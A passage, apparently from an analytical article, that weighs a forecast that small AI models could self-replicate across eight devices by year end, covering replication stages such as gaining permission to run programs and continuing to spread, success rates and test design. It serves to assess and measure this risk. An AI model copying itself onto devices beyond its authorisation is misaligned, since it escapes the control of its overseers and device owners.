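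The forecast also left little time. Air and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, tasks would become about 60% longer in the 80 days between the publication of Anthropic's study and the end of the year. Anthropic divides replication into four stages: finding a target, getting permission to run programs on it, setting up inference, and continuing to spread. A small model that could complete only one stage at a time would need to handle tasks four times as long, which would take eight months. A model that could complete two in a row would need four months, which is still too long. To manage all four by the end of the year, a model would already have to be able to complete three in a row.

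Reliability also has to improve. To reach all eight devices in 80% of trials, with one chance at each, a model needs to succeed in about 97% of installations. At 84%, the highest success rate that small models reached with the help of notes, it would reach all eight in only about a quarter of trials. 华尔街见闻 reports that letting Qwen3.5-9B consult a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did not help because the small model failed to produce useful questions when it got stuck.

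The best argument for Anthropic's date is that models can improve very suddenly at this kind of task. Claude Opus's score in Palisade's tests rose from 16% to 81% between the November 2025 and February 2026 releases. A model that can do every step separately may only need to get modestly better at catching its own mistakes to do them all together. Extrapolating a smooth trend would not predict such a jump, which could come before or after the predicted date.

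General test scores from the autumn don't show whether small models were on schedule. DaisyRose-27B improved quickly for a model of unchanged size on the harder version of Terminal-Bench, but it still failed most of the tasks. Installing a model on eight open devices could be easier than those tasks, so a model with a low score might still succeed at it.

The clearest check would be to repeat the eight-device test with a model of 30 billion parameters or fewer. The model would have to install copies of itself rather than Llama 3.1 8B, and make its decisions at the speed of the devices it had spread to. The test would also need many more than five trials, because a model that reached all eight devices only half the time would still equal or beat GLM-5.2's four out of five in 19% of five-trial tests.
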